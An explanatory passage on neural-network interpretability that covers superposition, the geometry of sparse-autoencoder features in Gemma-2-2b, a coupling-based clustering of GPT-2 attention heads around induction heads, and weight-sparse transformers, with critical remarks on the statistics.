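Two neurons can represent three features, for example with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in the feature's pattern, adds the products, and sets negative results to zero. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero, so the network makes no error even though the features share neurons. If the first two features appear together, however, each has a reading of only 0.5, so superposition works best when few features are present at once.

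Larger networks can represent many more patterns. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the typical cosine has a magnitude of about 0.036, so one active feature interferes very little with reading another. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in the space grows exponentially with d.

This arrangement undermines both clustering and lesions. In the two-neuron example, switching off the first neuron erases the first feature and lowers the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75. No grouping of the two neurons would put the three features in separate parts. In a language model, a cluster of neurons could contain parts of many functions, and one function could be spread across many clusters. Weights have the same problem, since *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*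 (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

Han and colleagues showed that neurons can be useful for finding broad divisions despite superposition. Features that rarely appear together can share neurons with little interference, so a neuron might help with arithmetic in one text and with emotions in another. In Han and colleagues' models, the overlap between domains was small but well above chance, which is consistent with some such sharing.

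### Do related features lie together?

Sparse autoencoders, which Bozoukov used on InceptionV1, let researchers look for features directly, as directions in a layer's activity. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that are active in the same texts also have directions that lie close together. They used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google.

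They ran the model on 50,000 documents and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens. For each pair of features, they counted the blocks in which both, one or neither were active, and calculated the phi coefficient:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, n₁₀ the number with only the first, and n₀₁ the number with only the second. a₁ and a₀ are the numbers of blocks with and without the first feature, and b₁ and b₀ are the same for the second. If each feature appears in 20 of 100 blocks and both appear in 15, φ is (15 × 75 − 5 × 5)/1,600, or 0.69. If they appeared together in 4 blocks, the number expected by chance, φ would be zero.

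Spectral clustering then grouped the features by φ, without using their directions. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the English group mainly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

Li and colleagues compared these groups with the directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by direction alone and measured how much information one grouping gave about the other. This agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average they got after shuffling the second grouping's labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers given random directions.

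Chance can't explain these results, but the standard deviations don't measure how well separated the groups are. With thousands of features, even a moderate relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The null model is also weak, because it assumes that a feature's direction is unrelated to when it is active. An autoencoder that divided one concept among several similar features would violate this assumption even if the model had no larger organization. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, finding that autoencoders break up continuous structures into many localized, partly redundant features.

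Features that are close in this sense have similar directions in one layer's state, so they may involve the same neurons. The groups are not separate regions of the network with few connections between them. Li and colleagues also did not lesion the groups, so their result is better evidence that information is organized by subject than that different parts of the network perform different tasks.

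### A weight graph for transformers

Researchers have rarely clustered the weights of a whole transformer. The graphs of Filan and colleagues relied on direct weights between neighbouring layers, but the components of a transformer communicate by adding to and reading from the token's state, so no single weight links them. Wang, who knows of no earlier map of a full transformer, instead calculates a coupling coefficient,

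C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W describes the directions in which one component writes, R describes the directions in which another reads, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. C ranges from 0 to 1. For two neurons, it is the cosine of the angle between the first one's outgoing weights and the second one's incoming weights, ignoring the sign. Random orientations give an average C² of 1/d, so superposition provides the baseline for the measure.

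In untrained models, nearly all pairs of attention heads were close to this baseline, but in the trained models, 70% to 89% of pairs were far from it. Some were strongly coupled and others were less coupled than chance. In the two models that Wang followed during training, the strong couplings appeared within the first thousand steps, and the weaker-than-chance couplings developed later.

To find groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, Wang kept only the couplings that were exceptional compared with those of other pairs of the same kind, the same number of layers apart. A standard community-detection method then divided the model's 144 heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, which help the model copy a sequence from earlier in the text.

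Wang tested this group by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. An intact model predicts the copy much better than the original tokens. Fixing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The effect also appeared in other models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

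The comparison with random sets exaggerates how distinctive the group is, because Wang chose the group for its five induction heads, and freezing those alone destroyed 60.8% of the improvement. A fairer control would combine the same five heads with 25 random ones. Still, freezing the whole group destroyed about 34 percentage points more, which suggests that some of its other heads contribute to copying. The functions of the other four groups remain untested, and the grouping covers only attention heads. Wang also measured couplings between neurons and found 78,861 pairs in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.23, where chance would produce essentially none. But these are only about one in 8,000 of the possible pairs, and Wang did not divide the neurons into communities.

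### Training for smaller circuits

Changing the training can make circuits easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, a stricter limit on connections than the wiring costs used in smaller networks. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

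Smaller circuits can still overlap, because two tasks that each use 1% of a network could use the same 1%. Showing that the sparse models are more modular would require comparing how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, or testing whether lesioning one task's circuit leaves performance on the other tasks intact.

Sparse training also makes individual weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. However, sparse models lose some of the language ability that dense training can produce. The researchers who built the sparse transformers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps to convert each model's internal states into the other's. The combined network still works when some layers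 come from the sparse model and others from the dense one, which could let researchers use a readable sparse circuit to study a dense model that they can't yet interpret directly.
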